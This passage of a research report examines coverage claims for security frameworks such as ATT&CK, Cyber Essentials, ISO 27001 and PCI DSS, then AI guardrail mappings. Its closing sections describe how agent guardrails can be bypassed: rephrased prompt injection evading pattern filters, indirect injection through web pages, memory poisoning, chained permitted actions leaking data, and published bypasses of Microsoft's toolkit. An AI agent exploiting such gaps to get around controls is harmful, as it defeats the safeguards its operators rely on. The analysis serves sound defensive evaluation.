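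This is a good defense of labels as explanations, because an analyst who gets the alert about the Windows utility can read the rule and consider both possibilities. Virkud and colleagues accept that experienced analysts can cope with varied labels, but they object to adding the labels up into a score. Practitioners at the risk-assessment company valued ATT&CK for explaining incidents, not for predicting them. Staff at one vendor welcomed the study, and the vendor's marketers hoped to use it against the emphasis on coverage in industry reports.

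MITRE had already warned users against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. It tells them not to aim for 100% coverage, because not every technique applies to every organization. Nor should they color a technique's box green after identifying one way of performing it, because attackers usually have others. But the page that gives this advice also recommends a tool for visualizing "defensive coverage", and MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts rules per technique for Sigma, Elastic and Splunk.

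The warning and the tools are compatible if defenders use coverage to decide what to work on next. Pennington and colleagues suggest comparing the techniques used by a group that threatens the company with those the company can already detect. An empty cell in that comparison marks a possible gap to investigate, and finding it doesn't require a coverage percentage.

### How MITRE's evaluations came to count false alarms

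MITRE also runs a more direct test. Since 2018 it has imitated the attacks of known hacking groups on a network where vendors have installed their products, and has published which steps each product detected. Vendors advertised these results too. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of one round. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that those 20 steps consisted of 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 substeps and recorded the other 152, but it raised an alarm for only 64, or 37% of the total.

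A product doesn't need to flag every substep, since many look harmless by themselves and one early alarm may be enough to stop an attack. But a reader of the 100% claim couldn't tell that a step counted as detected even when the product had missed some of its substeps.

Vendors could also do well by alerting on nearly everything. According to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, some had issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. In the 2024 round, MITRE added harmless background activity, tracked false positives and counted alerts. William Booth, who managed the evaluations for MITRE, said some vendors had detected 100% of the attack but had a false-positive rate of 90%. If that rate is the share of harmless actions that the product flagged, an attack was only about 1.1 times as likely as a harmless action to set off an alert,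 so the alerts barely helped analysts tell the two apart.

Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that the 2025 ATT&CK Evaluations included a test using only harmless activity, and that products from three of the 11 vendors blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test because the attacker's changes were too hard to distinguish from an administrator's. MITRE (2025) also gave more weight to reliable alerts with useful context.

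As the test became more demanding, fewer vendors took it. Techzine, a trade publication, counts 30 participants in 2022 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. In its withdrawal announcement, Palo Alto Networks still advertised "100% technique-level detections" from the previous two rounds.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, calls the evaluations "vendor theater" and says companies spend heavily on publicity instead of security. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, conceded that his team may have made the 2025 test too hard. A voluntary test is weaker evidence if vendors can leave when they expect a bad result, though it isn't clear that any of the three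 withdrew for that reason.

### What happens to a rule after it gets its label

A detection rule keeps its ATT&CK label even when it starts to catch less. If a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular program or account. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced 8,234 revisions of Sigma rules over nine years and found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in place after three years.

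Most of these exclusions probably made sense when somebody added them, because analysts start to ignore a rule that is nearly always wrong. But an attacker without special privileges could exploit 64% of the exclusions that depend on a file's name or location, and the coverage ratio doesn't reflect this loss of detection. Sigma has only one rule each for 84 of the 329 techniques it covers (a count that seems to include sub-techniques), and the study found no sign that maintainers revisited exclusions on those rules sooner than on others.

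Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026), in *Credible Threat Detection?*, also studied Sigma. They found that contributors keep tuning the rules to reduce false positives, but that quality control is partly informal. In some cases, changes by the community seemed to make commercial rules easier to evade.

Customers' systems can have larger gaps than the vendors' rule collections suggest. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports figures from CardinalOps, which sells software for managing detection rules. In data from hundreds of working installations, an average of 13% of the rules could never raise an alert, for example because of a missing log field. A coverage table based on the rules' labels would still count them. The 21% in the headline also appears to be a coverage figure, in which case "detecting" is too strong a word.

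MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense now proposes a finer measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) divides each technique into implementations, the distinct ways of carrying it out. If a company's rules detect two of eight known implementations, its coverage of that technique is 2/8 instead of a green box. The center's software also scores the rules for robustness (how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid) and precision (how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity).

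This would expose a rule that catches only one rare variant or mostly raises false alarms. However, the denominator contains only the implementations the center has identified. The software also scores each rule as written, so it can't tell whether the rule works on a particular company's network.

### A similar dispute in software testing

Software developers have long argued about code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. A test can run a line of code without checking that the line does the right thing, so full coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests would find a fault.

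Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes measured the connection between coverage and fault detection in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, introduced small artificial faults and counted how many each suite found. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more faults because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults found was only low to moderate. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, argued that comparing suites of the same size is unrealistic and that researchers should account for size in other ways.

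Virkud and colleagues read the products' detection rules but didn't test them against attacks, so their results don't show whether a product with 55% coverage catches more attacks than one with 48%.

Low coverage is also a clearer warning in software testing than in ATT&CK mapping. Tests can't reveal a fault in code they never run, but a rule with a different label may well catch an "uncovered" ATT&CK technique, as the Elastic and Splunk rules would. A tool can also record which lines of code ran, while an ATT&CK label depends on somebody's judgment.

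### What carries over to AI risk lists

AI risk lists also have categories much broader than what a control acts on. Prompt injection is a single entry on OWASP's list, but attackers can hide instructions in a web page, an email or an image, and a vendor whose guardrail catches only one of these can still mark the category as covered. Labels are also likely to vary, since vendors could list a filter for malicious instructions under prompt injection on one OWASP list or under goal hijacking on the other. False positives matter just as much, because a guardrail that blocked every request would cover every category of harmful output. And if a developer loosens a guardrail after users complain, the coverage mapping can stay the same.

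The ATT&CK percentages don't carry over to OWASP's lists. ATT&CK has 191 techniques, many unsuited to detection rules, and none of the three commercial products covered more than 55%. OWASP's lists have ten entries each, and Microsoft already claims to address all ten on one of them. Coverage of such a short list will probably distinguish between vendors even less than coverage of ATT&CK does.

ATT&CK also contains only behavior observed in real attacks, so defenders can check which techniques their likely attackers use. Some entries in AI risk taxonomies, such as the welfare of AI systems, have no comparable record. Other AI risks involve no attacker, so the findings about evasion matter less for them. For example, when a model gives bad medical advice to an honest user, nobody is trying to get around the filter.

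Virkud and colleagues' method would also be hard to repeat on guardrails. The text of a Sigma rule determines which log entries it matches, so outsiders can study thousands of rules without running any. Many guardrails are machine-learning models, and even a researcher with full access to one would have to test it on examples to find out what it blocks.

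## What adopting NIST, ISO and similar controls did to security

Organizations have used frameworks of cybersecurity controls for about two decades, so researchers have had time to study what happened to the adopters. A framework can reduce harm only if an organization adopts it and installs the controls, the controls work, and the organization then has fewer or smaller incidents.

A company can adopt a security standard without becoming more secure. It may get a certificate to win a contract, using controls it already had. It may install a control and then neglect it. Or the control may work, but against an attack that nobody attempts.

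Most of the available studies test only one or two of the steps between adopting a framework and reducing harm, so their results can't be read as the effect of adoption. In an invented example, adopting a framework leads a company to install 80% of the controls it lacked, 75% of the new controls work, and each working control prevents half of the harm it addresses. If every missing control addresses the same amount of harm, adoption prevents 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30% of the harm that the missing controls address. A researcher who studied only the working controls would report 50%.

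### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The most favorable evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the UK government launched in 2014. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration of computers and network devices, limits on what each user can access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organization completes a self-assessment, which a licensed certification body reviews. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the organization's systems. Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* traces the list to a government investigation of attacks on several large organizations. The investigators concluded that one or more of the five controls would have stopped those attacks from progressing.

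The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2024) reported that having the five controls in place makes an organization 92% less likely to file a cyber insurance claim. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Clark, said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

The figure is unusual because it links certification to incidents. Its value depends on who the uncertified organizations were. The NCSC credits "insurers", but Anne W, who works there, names a single source, the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) reports that an earlier figure of 80%, from claims made in 2022, came from comparing certified organizations with those that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. The comparison group for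 the 92% was probably similar.

That is better than a comparison with all uninsured companies, but it still has several problems. The free policy is only for UK organizations with a turnover below £20 million, and it pays up to £25,000, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies. Certified organizations get the policy automatically if they opt in, while the others presumably bought it. A company that pays for cyber insurance may expect to need it, and one with a free policy may forget to claim. Both would widen the gap even if the two groups were equally secure.

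Self-selection is the larger problem, because careful organizations may be more likely to seek a certificate. Pye Tait Consulting asked certified organizations how fully they would have implemented each of the five controls without the scheme. Average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If those answers are accurate, most of these organizations would have had few claims anyway.

They may be overrating themselves, though. The NCSC reports that around 40% of certified sole traders and small organizations said they were implementing the controls for the first time. One large company told Pye Tait that the scheme had led it to find 500 to 600 end-of-life machines that nobody would otherwise have been monitoring. Certification therefore seems to lead a sizable minority of organizations to adopt controls they didn't have before.

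A simple model shows how much self-selection matters. Let *s* be the number of claims that certified organizations would have made without the controls, as a fraction of the claims made by an equal number of uncertified ones. Let *e* be the share of claims that the controls prevent. Then:

claims by certified organizations ÷ claims by uncertified ones = s × (1 − e)

A 92% reduction means that this ratio is 0.08, which is compatible with very different values of *e*.

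| Claims that certified organizations would have made anyway, relative to uncertified ones (s) | Share of claims that the controls prevent (e) |
|---|---|
| The same number (1) | 92% |
| Half as many (0.5) | 84% |
| A fifth as many (0.2) | 60% |
| 92% fewer (0.08) | 0% |

The last row is hard to believe, so the controls probably did prevent some claims. The data don't show which of the other rows is correct. Even a correct value of *e* would measure the effect of the controls, not of the certificate, because organizations may have installed the controls anyway. But the figure understates the effect of the controls if the comparison group included uncertified businesses that had them. In a 2023 government survey, a fifth of all businesses said they had all five controls, far more than had certificates.

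The government can't settle the matter with its own records. In December 2025, a member of Parliament asked how many organizations that had reported incidents were already in the scheme. The minister, Narayan (2025), replied in *Cybercrime* that the government doesn't hold that data, and then cited the 92% figure as grounds for confidence. According to an earlier ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the government also doesn't know how many payouts the free insurance makes.

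National statistics cannot show whether the scheme works either. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* sets the government's satisfaction against record levels of cyberattacks, but also notes that fewer than 1% of eligible organizations had a certificate. With so few organizations certified, the scheme could work very well without visibly affecting the national total.

### What the government's evaluation measured

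Clark also cited Pye Tait's finding that 82% of certified organizations were confident that the controls protect them against common threats. Only 28% were very confident, and the other 54% were quite confident. The survey had 606 respondents with current or lapsed certificates.

Confidence is a poor measure of security here. Pye Tait surveyed 516 organizations that had never been certified and found similarly high levels of confidence and perceived understanding to those in the certified group, so these answers have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Pye Tait attributed the result to likely overconfidence among the uncertified, which may be right, but the certified group could be overconfident too.

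Certification bodies, which earn fees from the scheme, sent the survey to organizations they had assessed, so the sample wasn't random. Pye Tait doesn't know how many organizations received the survey, and it didn't match certified organizations with similar uncertified ones. It considered surveying organizations before and after certification, which would have been more informative, but that would have taken at least a year longer.

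Pye Tait didn't try to measure the scheme's effect on the number of attacks, reasoning that successful attacks are rare and that victims may not disclose them. It did ask 315 users whether they had noticed a reduction in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers. Of these, 8% had, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

A more promising result comes from St James's Place, a wealth management company that asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, the higher certificate, which includes technical tests. The NCSC reports that security incidents then fell by about 80%. Self-selection is less of a concern here than in the insurance data because the company asked the whole network. However, the NCSC gives no incident counts and no comparison group. If the company acted after an unusually bad year, incidents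 would probably have fallen somewhat without the program.

### Testing the five controls against known vulnerabilities

Jose Such and colleagues took a more technical approach and asked which known software weaknesses the five controls would stop if an organization had installed them properly. This tests only what working controls can do, not whether organizations adopt them.

Pye Tait Consulting reports that its 2015 study looked at 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls mitigated 99% of them, and without the controls none were mitigated. That baseline is unrealistic because almost every company has a firewall or some malware protection, even without a certificate.

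A paper from 2019 gives more detail. Of 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities, 137 affected at least one of the small companies in the study. The controls fully mitigated 69% of the 137, or about 95 vulnerabilities. They partly mitigated about 40 and did nothing about two. A figure of 98 or 99% is therefore correct only if partial protection counts in full. (Pye Tait describes the companies as 20 real businesses, while Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, describe four hypothetical ones. Both may be right if Such and colleagues built model networks from a survey.)

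Woods and Seymour expect the controls to do much worse in practice. The test assumed that companies install security updates promptly, and many don't. It also drew vulnerabilities at random, but attackers choose the ones that offer the best return for their effort, and only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

Selecting vulnerabilities at random could understate or overstate how well the controls stop real attacks. The controls might stop nearly all attacks if attackers mostly exploit old flaws for which updates exist, but the two unmitigated vulnerabilities could matter more than the other 135 if attackers look for whatever the controls miss. The results show that the five controls are relevant to most weaknesses of this type, which is more than most coverage mappings establish, but they don't show how many attacks a certified company avoids.

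### Which controls went with fewer incidents

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies that compared security measures with incidents at real organizations, to find out which measures work against attackers. Eleven studies came from industry, mainly insurers and security companies, and seven from universities. Because the studies used different definitions of controls and incidents, Woods and Seymour compared how each study ranked its controls instead of pooling the effect sizes.

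Attack surface management came first. It means removing or locking down anything an attacker can reach that the organization doesn't need, such as open network ports and services on the internet. Patch cadence, or how quickly an organization installs security updates, came second. In data from the insurer Coalition, policyholders with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

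The insurance broker Marsh linked companies' answers on security questionnaires to insurance claims. The table shows part of its ranking, where a higher number means a stronger association with fewer claims.

| Control | Strength of association with fewer claims |
|---|---|
| Hardening (secure configuration of systems) | 5.58 |
| Management of administrators' access | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 |
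| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

The weak result for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is surprising because a Microsoft study of individual accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. A company may lose much of that benefit by protecting some accounts and forgetting others, since an attacker needs only one way in. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers than the average Microsoft user. Either way, a company could truthfully report that it has the control and get far less protection than the Microsoft study suggests.

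Marsh tested the controls one at a time, and companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well, so its numbers don't isolate the effect of each control. Another study found that organizations with multi-factor authentication paid ransoms in 69% of ransomware incidents, compared with 81% for organizations without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help anyone restore encrypted files, so the difference is probably because the organizations that use it are better run in general.

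Size can also outweigh the effect of controls. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in network abuse. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Despite these weaknesses, the top two results are fairly credible. They recur in several datasets and make technical sense, since an attacker can't exploit a disabled service or a patched flaw. Commercial bias doesn't explain them well. Vendors and insurers produced much of the data, but the best-performing measures are routine system administration, which is hard to sell as a product.

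### Why a longer checklist doesn't follow

These results support a few controls more than a full framework. If a checklist gave one point for each control in Marsh's table, a company missing only hardening would score the same as one missing only multi-factor authentication, although hardening had a far stronger association with fewer claims. Most items in a catalog such as NIST's SP 800-53 have no comparable evidence. That doesn't make them useless, because Woods and Seymour warn that researchers have studied what they can easily measure, often by scanning networks from outside, so internal controls are underrepresented.

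The same review concludes that how an organization implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. A yes-or-no question about security updates doesn't distinguish companies that install them within a week from those that take a year. Some choices that mattered, such as how to host email, don't appear as controls in most frameworks. Among companies insured by At-Bay, 0.19% of those that ran their own Microsoft Exchange email servers made a claim, compared with 0.07% of those that used Google's cloud email.

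Woods and Seymour go further and argue that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. They would rather have governments fund shared resources, such as a public catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. They think a rule to fix every vulnerability within a set period would waste effort because attackers never use most of them.

The evidence in the review doesn't fully support this conclusion. One survey of Israeli companies found that six easy controls together, including a strong password policy and up-to-date software, were associated with a drop in the share of companies reporting an attack, from 80% to 42%. Those figures are self-reported and may also reflect better management, but they are some evidence for short checklists.

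Cyber Essentials resembles such a list. Firewalls and secure configuration reduce the attack surface, and its rule on updates covers how quickly an organisation installs them as well as whether it does. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts, told Pye Tait that it now installs security updates within 14 days of release. Such a requirement measures part of how well a control works. The case against mandates is stronger for long lists of items that an auditor can only mark as present or absent.

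### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

A framework could still leave gaps even if every required control were present. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) looked for such gaps in three US standards: the tax authority's Publication 1075, for agencies that receive federal tax data; the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), for businesses that handle credit card data; and part of a standard for the electric grid.

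At least three researchers read each standard line by line, assuming that an organization did what the text required and nothing more. They found 148 security issues, 81 of them in Publication 1075's 309 controls. The researchers rated two of those 81 as extremely high risk, 13 as high, 32 as moderate and 34 as low.

Some issues were omissions. Publication 1075 described how to restore a system from backups after an attack but didn't require checking first whether the attacker had infected the backups. It also required an inventory of devices but not a comparison with the devices that should be there, so a technician could comply and still list an intruder's machine as legitimate. PCI DSS applied only to the part of a network that holds card data, so a company could pass with no controls elsewhere, even though an attacker might enter through another part and move to the one with the card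 data.

In other cases, the required measure was harmful. Publication 1075 made users change their passwords periodically, which encourages people to write them down near their desks. An organization could have been safer by not complying with this requirement.

Stevens and colleagues found problems with 40 of the technical controls in Publication 1075. These controls come largely from NIST's SP 800-53, so the findings are relevant to that catalog too, although some of the problems may come from the way the tax authority adapted it.

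Four compliance experts reviewed 49 of the 148 issues. They confirmed 36, judged 10 plausible and rejected three. The paper's abstract says that the 36 were present in the experts' own environments, but according to its method section, an issue also counted as confirmed if the expert had seen related problems in the past.

The best check was on Publication 1075, because two officials at New York City Cyber Command could inspect a network that had to comply with it. They confirmed 17 of 20 issues, but the selection favored serious issues, so the same rate may not hold for the rest.

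The two officials also explained why an organization may be safer than the standard it follows requires. They rejected an issue about unprotected names because New York already encrypted whole tax records. An automatic alert for every new device solved the inventory problem. These measures went beyond the standard, and another organization might pass the same audit without them.

Stevens and colleagues didn't compare compliant organizations with noncompliant ones or count any breaches. An organization that ignored all three standards might have most of the same problems and many more. The study is strong evidence that full compliance doesn't provide full protection, but it isn't evidence that compliance doesn't help.

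All four experts had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST says its guidance isn't meant for that. A table that maps a product to every control in Publication 1075 would look complete but would have the same gaps as the publication.

### Symbolic adoption in hospitals

The studies so far treat all adoption alike, but organizations adopt security measures for different reasons. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) separated substantive adopters, which build security into their daily routines, from symbolic adopters, which adopt it mainly to look legitimate. Symbolic adoption is close to what this report calls compliance theater, although a symbolic adopter may still gain some protection.

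The researchers combined three sources of data on more than 5,000 US hospitals, which had 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups with different patterns of breaches over time. The group they labeled symbolic contained more small, old, for-profit and faith-based hospitals, and fewer academic ones. Security investments were less effective there, and breaches were more likely. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more security technology didn't reduce breaches by itself, and its effect depended on the kind of hospital that used it.

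This is some of the most direct evidence that the same control can be worth more in one organization than in another. But the researchers inferred symbolic adoption from a hospital's characteristics and didn't observe how its staff used the technology. A small, old hospital might get the same results because it lacks the money or specialists to run its security tools well, and it would need a different remedy from a hospital that adopted them only for appearance.

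### ISO/IEC 27001 certificates

There is less evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 than its popularity would suggest. A certificate confirms that an organization has a system for managing information security, and the organization chooses its controls based on its own risk assessment. In a Pye Tait Consulting survey of 53 organizations that had this certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that certified organizations can still have gaps in basic protection.

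The software company SolarWinds is the best-known example of a breach at a certified company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it held attestations for ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an American audit of service providers, throughout the period when attackers had compromised the system it used to build its software. The breach shows that certification doesn't guarantee security, but a single case can't show whether certified companies have fewer breaches on average.

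In *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, 18% of firms reported at least one security incident in 2021. After adjustment for size, technology use and other factors, firms with a cybersecurity certification were on average 1.4 percentage points more likely to report one, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.58). The study included cybersecurity certifications in general, not only ISO/IEC 27001.

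This result doesn't prove that certification has no effect. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3.6 percentage points fewer incidents to 6.4 points more. That range includes a drop from 18% to 15%, which would be worthwhile. A reduction near 92% is far outside it, but the two figures measure different things, because the Canadian survey counted incidents of any size, most of which would never lead to an insurance claim.

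The comparison may also be unfair to certified firms. They may detect more attacks because they monitor their systems more closely, and they may have sought certification because attackers were already targeting them. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organizations repeatedly, gives some support for the second explanation. Organizations that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview. Minor incidents had no clear effect.

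Incidents can therefore lead organizations to adopt controls, and a survey at a single point in time would make adopters look accident-prone. This bias makes the controls look less effective, whereas careful organizations choosing to adopt them makes the controls look more effective. Nobody can tell from the Canadian data which bias was larger.

### PCI DSS and federal audits

Research on PCI DSS often measures how many companies follow the standard rather than whether it works. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) gives the standard a "success rate" of 32%, compared with 92% for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and 87% for the EU's data protection law. The 32% is the share of organizations that had implemented PCI DSS. For the two laws, the paper counts fewer penalties as more success, so a law would score very high if its regulator never penalized anyone.

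Neither number measures breaches. The 32% does show that organizations often adopt controls on paper without fully implementing them, even when they can be fined. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that monthly fines can range from $5,000 to $100,000.

An audit also describes an organization on a particular date, so even an accurate certificate can be out of date weeks later. Auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. Stevens and colleagues cite the case alongside evidence that many organizations tidy up before an audit and then neglect maintenance until the next one.

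One indirect argument for these standards comes from *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025), which tracked incidents before and after organizations improved their security. Financial organizations, already subject to rules such as PCI DSS and ISO/IEC 27001, reduced their incidents by 4 to 9%, while an organization outside that group reduced its incidents by 43%. The paper suggests that the financial organizations had less room to improve because their security was already better.

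The counts are too small to support this argument. Incidents at the three financial organizations with reported counts fell from 11 to 10, from 14 to 13 and from 24 to 23, and a drop of one could easily be chance. The standards may have given these organizations a good start, but one would also expect a small later improvement if the new measures didn't suit them.

US federal agencies are legally required to follow NIST's security standards, and each agency's inspector general evaluates its security program every year. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, inspectors general judged only seven of 23 large civilian agencies to have effective programs in fiscal year 2020.

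Sixteen agencies had therefore adopted NIST's controls, as the law required, but their own auditors did not consider their programs effective. The audits mostly rate how mature an agency's processes are. To learn whether the frameworks reduce harm, researchers would have to compare incidents at the seven agencies with those at the other 16, allowing for some agencies being much more attractive targets.

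### How far the evidence goes

The best-supported claim in this literature, and the narrowest, is that organizations that expose fewer services to the internet and fix known flaws quickly have fewer incidents. At least part of that difference is probably causal. Cyber Essentials concentrates on measures of this kind, so it plausibly prevents a good share of common attacks on small organizations. The 92% figure is too vulnerable to self-selection to measure the size of the effect.

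The evidence doesn't establish whether adopting ISO/IEC 27001, PCI DSS or NIST's control catalogs reduces security incidents. A vendor that maps its guardrail to one of these frameworks therefore can't rely on the framework having a proven safety record. The vendor would still have to show that the guardrail works and that the framework item it maps to matters for the harm in question.

Better evidence is possible for at least one scheme. According to the NCSC, a government program has given 525 small organizations free help with Cyber Essentials. If a future round had more applicants than places, the government could choose participants by lottery and compare their security incidents over the following years with those of the applicants who missed out. The lottery would remove the main objection to the insurance figure, because the organizations that got help would be no more careful at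 the start than those that didn't.

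## What "this guardrail covers category X" asserts and how to test it

A vendor can truthfully say that a guardrail "covers" a category and mean any of at least five claims, each stronger than the last.

| Step | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product has a feature related to X | Documentation or source code |
| 2 | The feature is switched on | The settings of the customer's own system |
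| 3 | Somebody has tested it on X | A description of the test, with the product version and the date |
| 4 | It catches a stated share of X | The miss rate, the false-positive rate and the number of test cases |
| 5 | It still does so in deployment, against people trying to defeat it | Results from live use and from outside testers who try to get past it |

Evidence for a higher step doesn't guarantee that the lower ones hold for every customer. A laboratory may find that a filter catches 90% of hateful messages, but a customer who never switched the filter on gets no protection from it. Vendors often can't see their customers' settings, so for the second claim, that the filter is on, they can usually describe only the default.

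### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released its toolkit on April 2, 2026, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. Before an AI agent can take an action, such as reading a database or sending a message, this free software checks the action against the customer's rules. Microsoft announced it as the first toolkit to address all ten of OWASP's agentic risks, and the announcement gave one line to each. Microsoft's later self-assessment, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, is more detailed. The announcement and the self-assessment describe different mechanisms for the same risks, as these three rows show.

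| Risk | Mechanism in the launch post | Mechanism in the self-assessment | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Sandboxing and a security gateway for tools | Lists of allowed and forbidden tools, with limits on how often an agent can use each | Full |
| Goal hijacking | A classifier that judges the intent of a message | Blocking of messages that match certain text patterns | Full |
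| Human-agent trust exploitation | Approval workflows that can require several people | A log that shows reviewers what the agent did | Partial |

The mechanism for tool misuse is the strongest of the three. If the rules forbid deleting files, the toolkit refuses the request even if someone has persuaded the model to make it. But the toolkit checks each action separately, so it can't detect a harmful combination of permitted ones. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and to post messages. It could post the customer list in a public channel without breaking a rule.

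Goal hijacking means that someone else's text changes what the agent is trying to do. A list of text patterns can stop wording the customer expects, but it will miss the same request in different words. Microsoft also concedes that the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a web page the agent reads. That is one of the main ways to hijack an agent, so the "Full" rating is hard to justify. The rules on tools are valuable because they limit what a hijacked agent can do, but that is different from preventing the hijacking.

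Human-agent trust becomes a risk when users believe an agent too readily, whether someone exploits that trust or the harm is accidental. An approval workflow gives people a chance to stop a risky action, and requiring several approvals protects against one careless person. However, approval depends on the human judgment that this risk undermines, so everyone may approve if the agent's explanation is convincing but wrong.

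It isn't clear that the toolkit has this workflow. In the self-assessment, Microsoft lists the lack of built-in approval workflows as a known gap, but an earlier Microsoft self-assessment, *NIST RFI* (2026), counted human approval among the toolkit's controls. Microsoft produced the earlier one in March 2026 with an automated keyword search of the project's files. For "human-in-the-loop policies", it cites one of Microsoft's own OWASP mappings, which is another coverage mapping rather than a working control.

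The row for memory poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the information an agent stores for later, varies even more between documents. The launch post lists a vote among several models as the defense. The self-assessment lists a tamper-evident log, rates coverage as partial and notes that the toolkit doesn't check the integrity of stored memories. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside summary, says it does. The software has changed quickly, so each description may have been right for some version, but a buyer can't tell from the tables which mechanism the current version has.

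The self-assessment is more candid than the launch post. It has eleven rows, one more than OWASP's top ten, with eight rated as full coverage and three as partial. Given these ratings, the claim to "address all ten" is true only in the weakest sense, that the toolkit has something related to each risk.

The customer determines whether the features are switched on. Microsoft warns that if a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". For live systems, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that avoids this by forbidding everything the rules don't explicitly allow.

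The toolkit also comes with software tests, which check that the code does what its developers intended. Microsoft counted more than 9,500 at launch, and *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* gives a later figure of more than 13,000, including 992 that compare the software with its own specifications. The same summary reports that 0.00% of policy violations get through. That is a good result for the part of the software that enforces rules, but an action counts as a violation only if the customer wrote a rule against it, so posting the customer list would not count without one.

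The best source on the share of real attacks that the toolkit stops is the NIST self-assessment, where Microsoft admits that its empirical studies of attacks are limited and its quantitative analysis of effectiveness is missing. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* repeated the ten-risk mapping and the number of software tests without noting that such a figure was missing. Rubinlake found no cited use in live systems and reports that independent testers published 15 ways around the toolkit, although they considered the architecture sound on paper. Customers would need to check whether the current version fixes them.

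Microsoft also mentions two incidents caused by placeholder functions meant to verify whether one agent could trust another, which always returned yes. Someone mapping coverage from the code would have found a verification feature, and the settings would have shown it switched on. One test with an untrustworthy agent would have exposed the problem. Microsoft's code review tool now flags such placeholders as critical.

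### What Lakera leaves to the customer

Lakera's tables are more useful to a buyer because they divide the work between Lakera and the customer. Each of the 20 rows for OWASP's two lists has an entry for the customer's own architecture. For goal hijacking, Lakera screens the agent's inputs and its tools' responses, while the customer has to separate instructions from data and restrict what the agent can do. For human-agent trust exploitation, Lakera lists its content filters and leaves human oversight to the customer. Microsoft's launch post, by contrast, counted a form of human oversight as part of the product.

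Some of Lakera's cells are empty. The product has no run-time guardrail for supply-chain risks, for example, although it flags suspicious components before the agent runs. An empty cell means only that the risk isn't where that part of the product mainly contributes. Custom guardrails "detect some patterns" of unbounded consumption, where an application uses far more computing resources than it should, and the customer has to set limits and quotas.

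Lakera's notes also help establish whether a guardrail is on. Its run-time protection checks text that the customer's software sends through an interface, and built-in connections to agent platforms are still only planned. A customer that sends user messages but forgets tool responses therefore gets only part of the protection listed for goal hijacking.

Lakera makes a more precise version of the first claim than Microsoft did, but its tables give no catch rates either.

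### Guard models and the AILuminate benchmark

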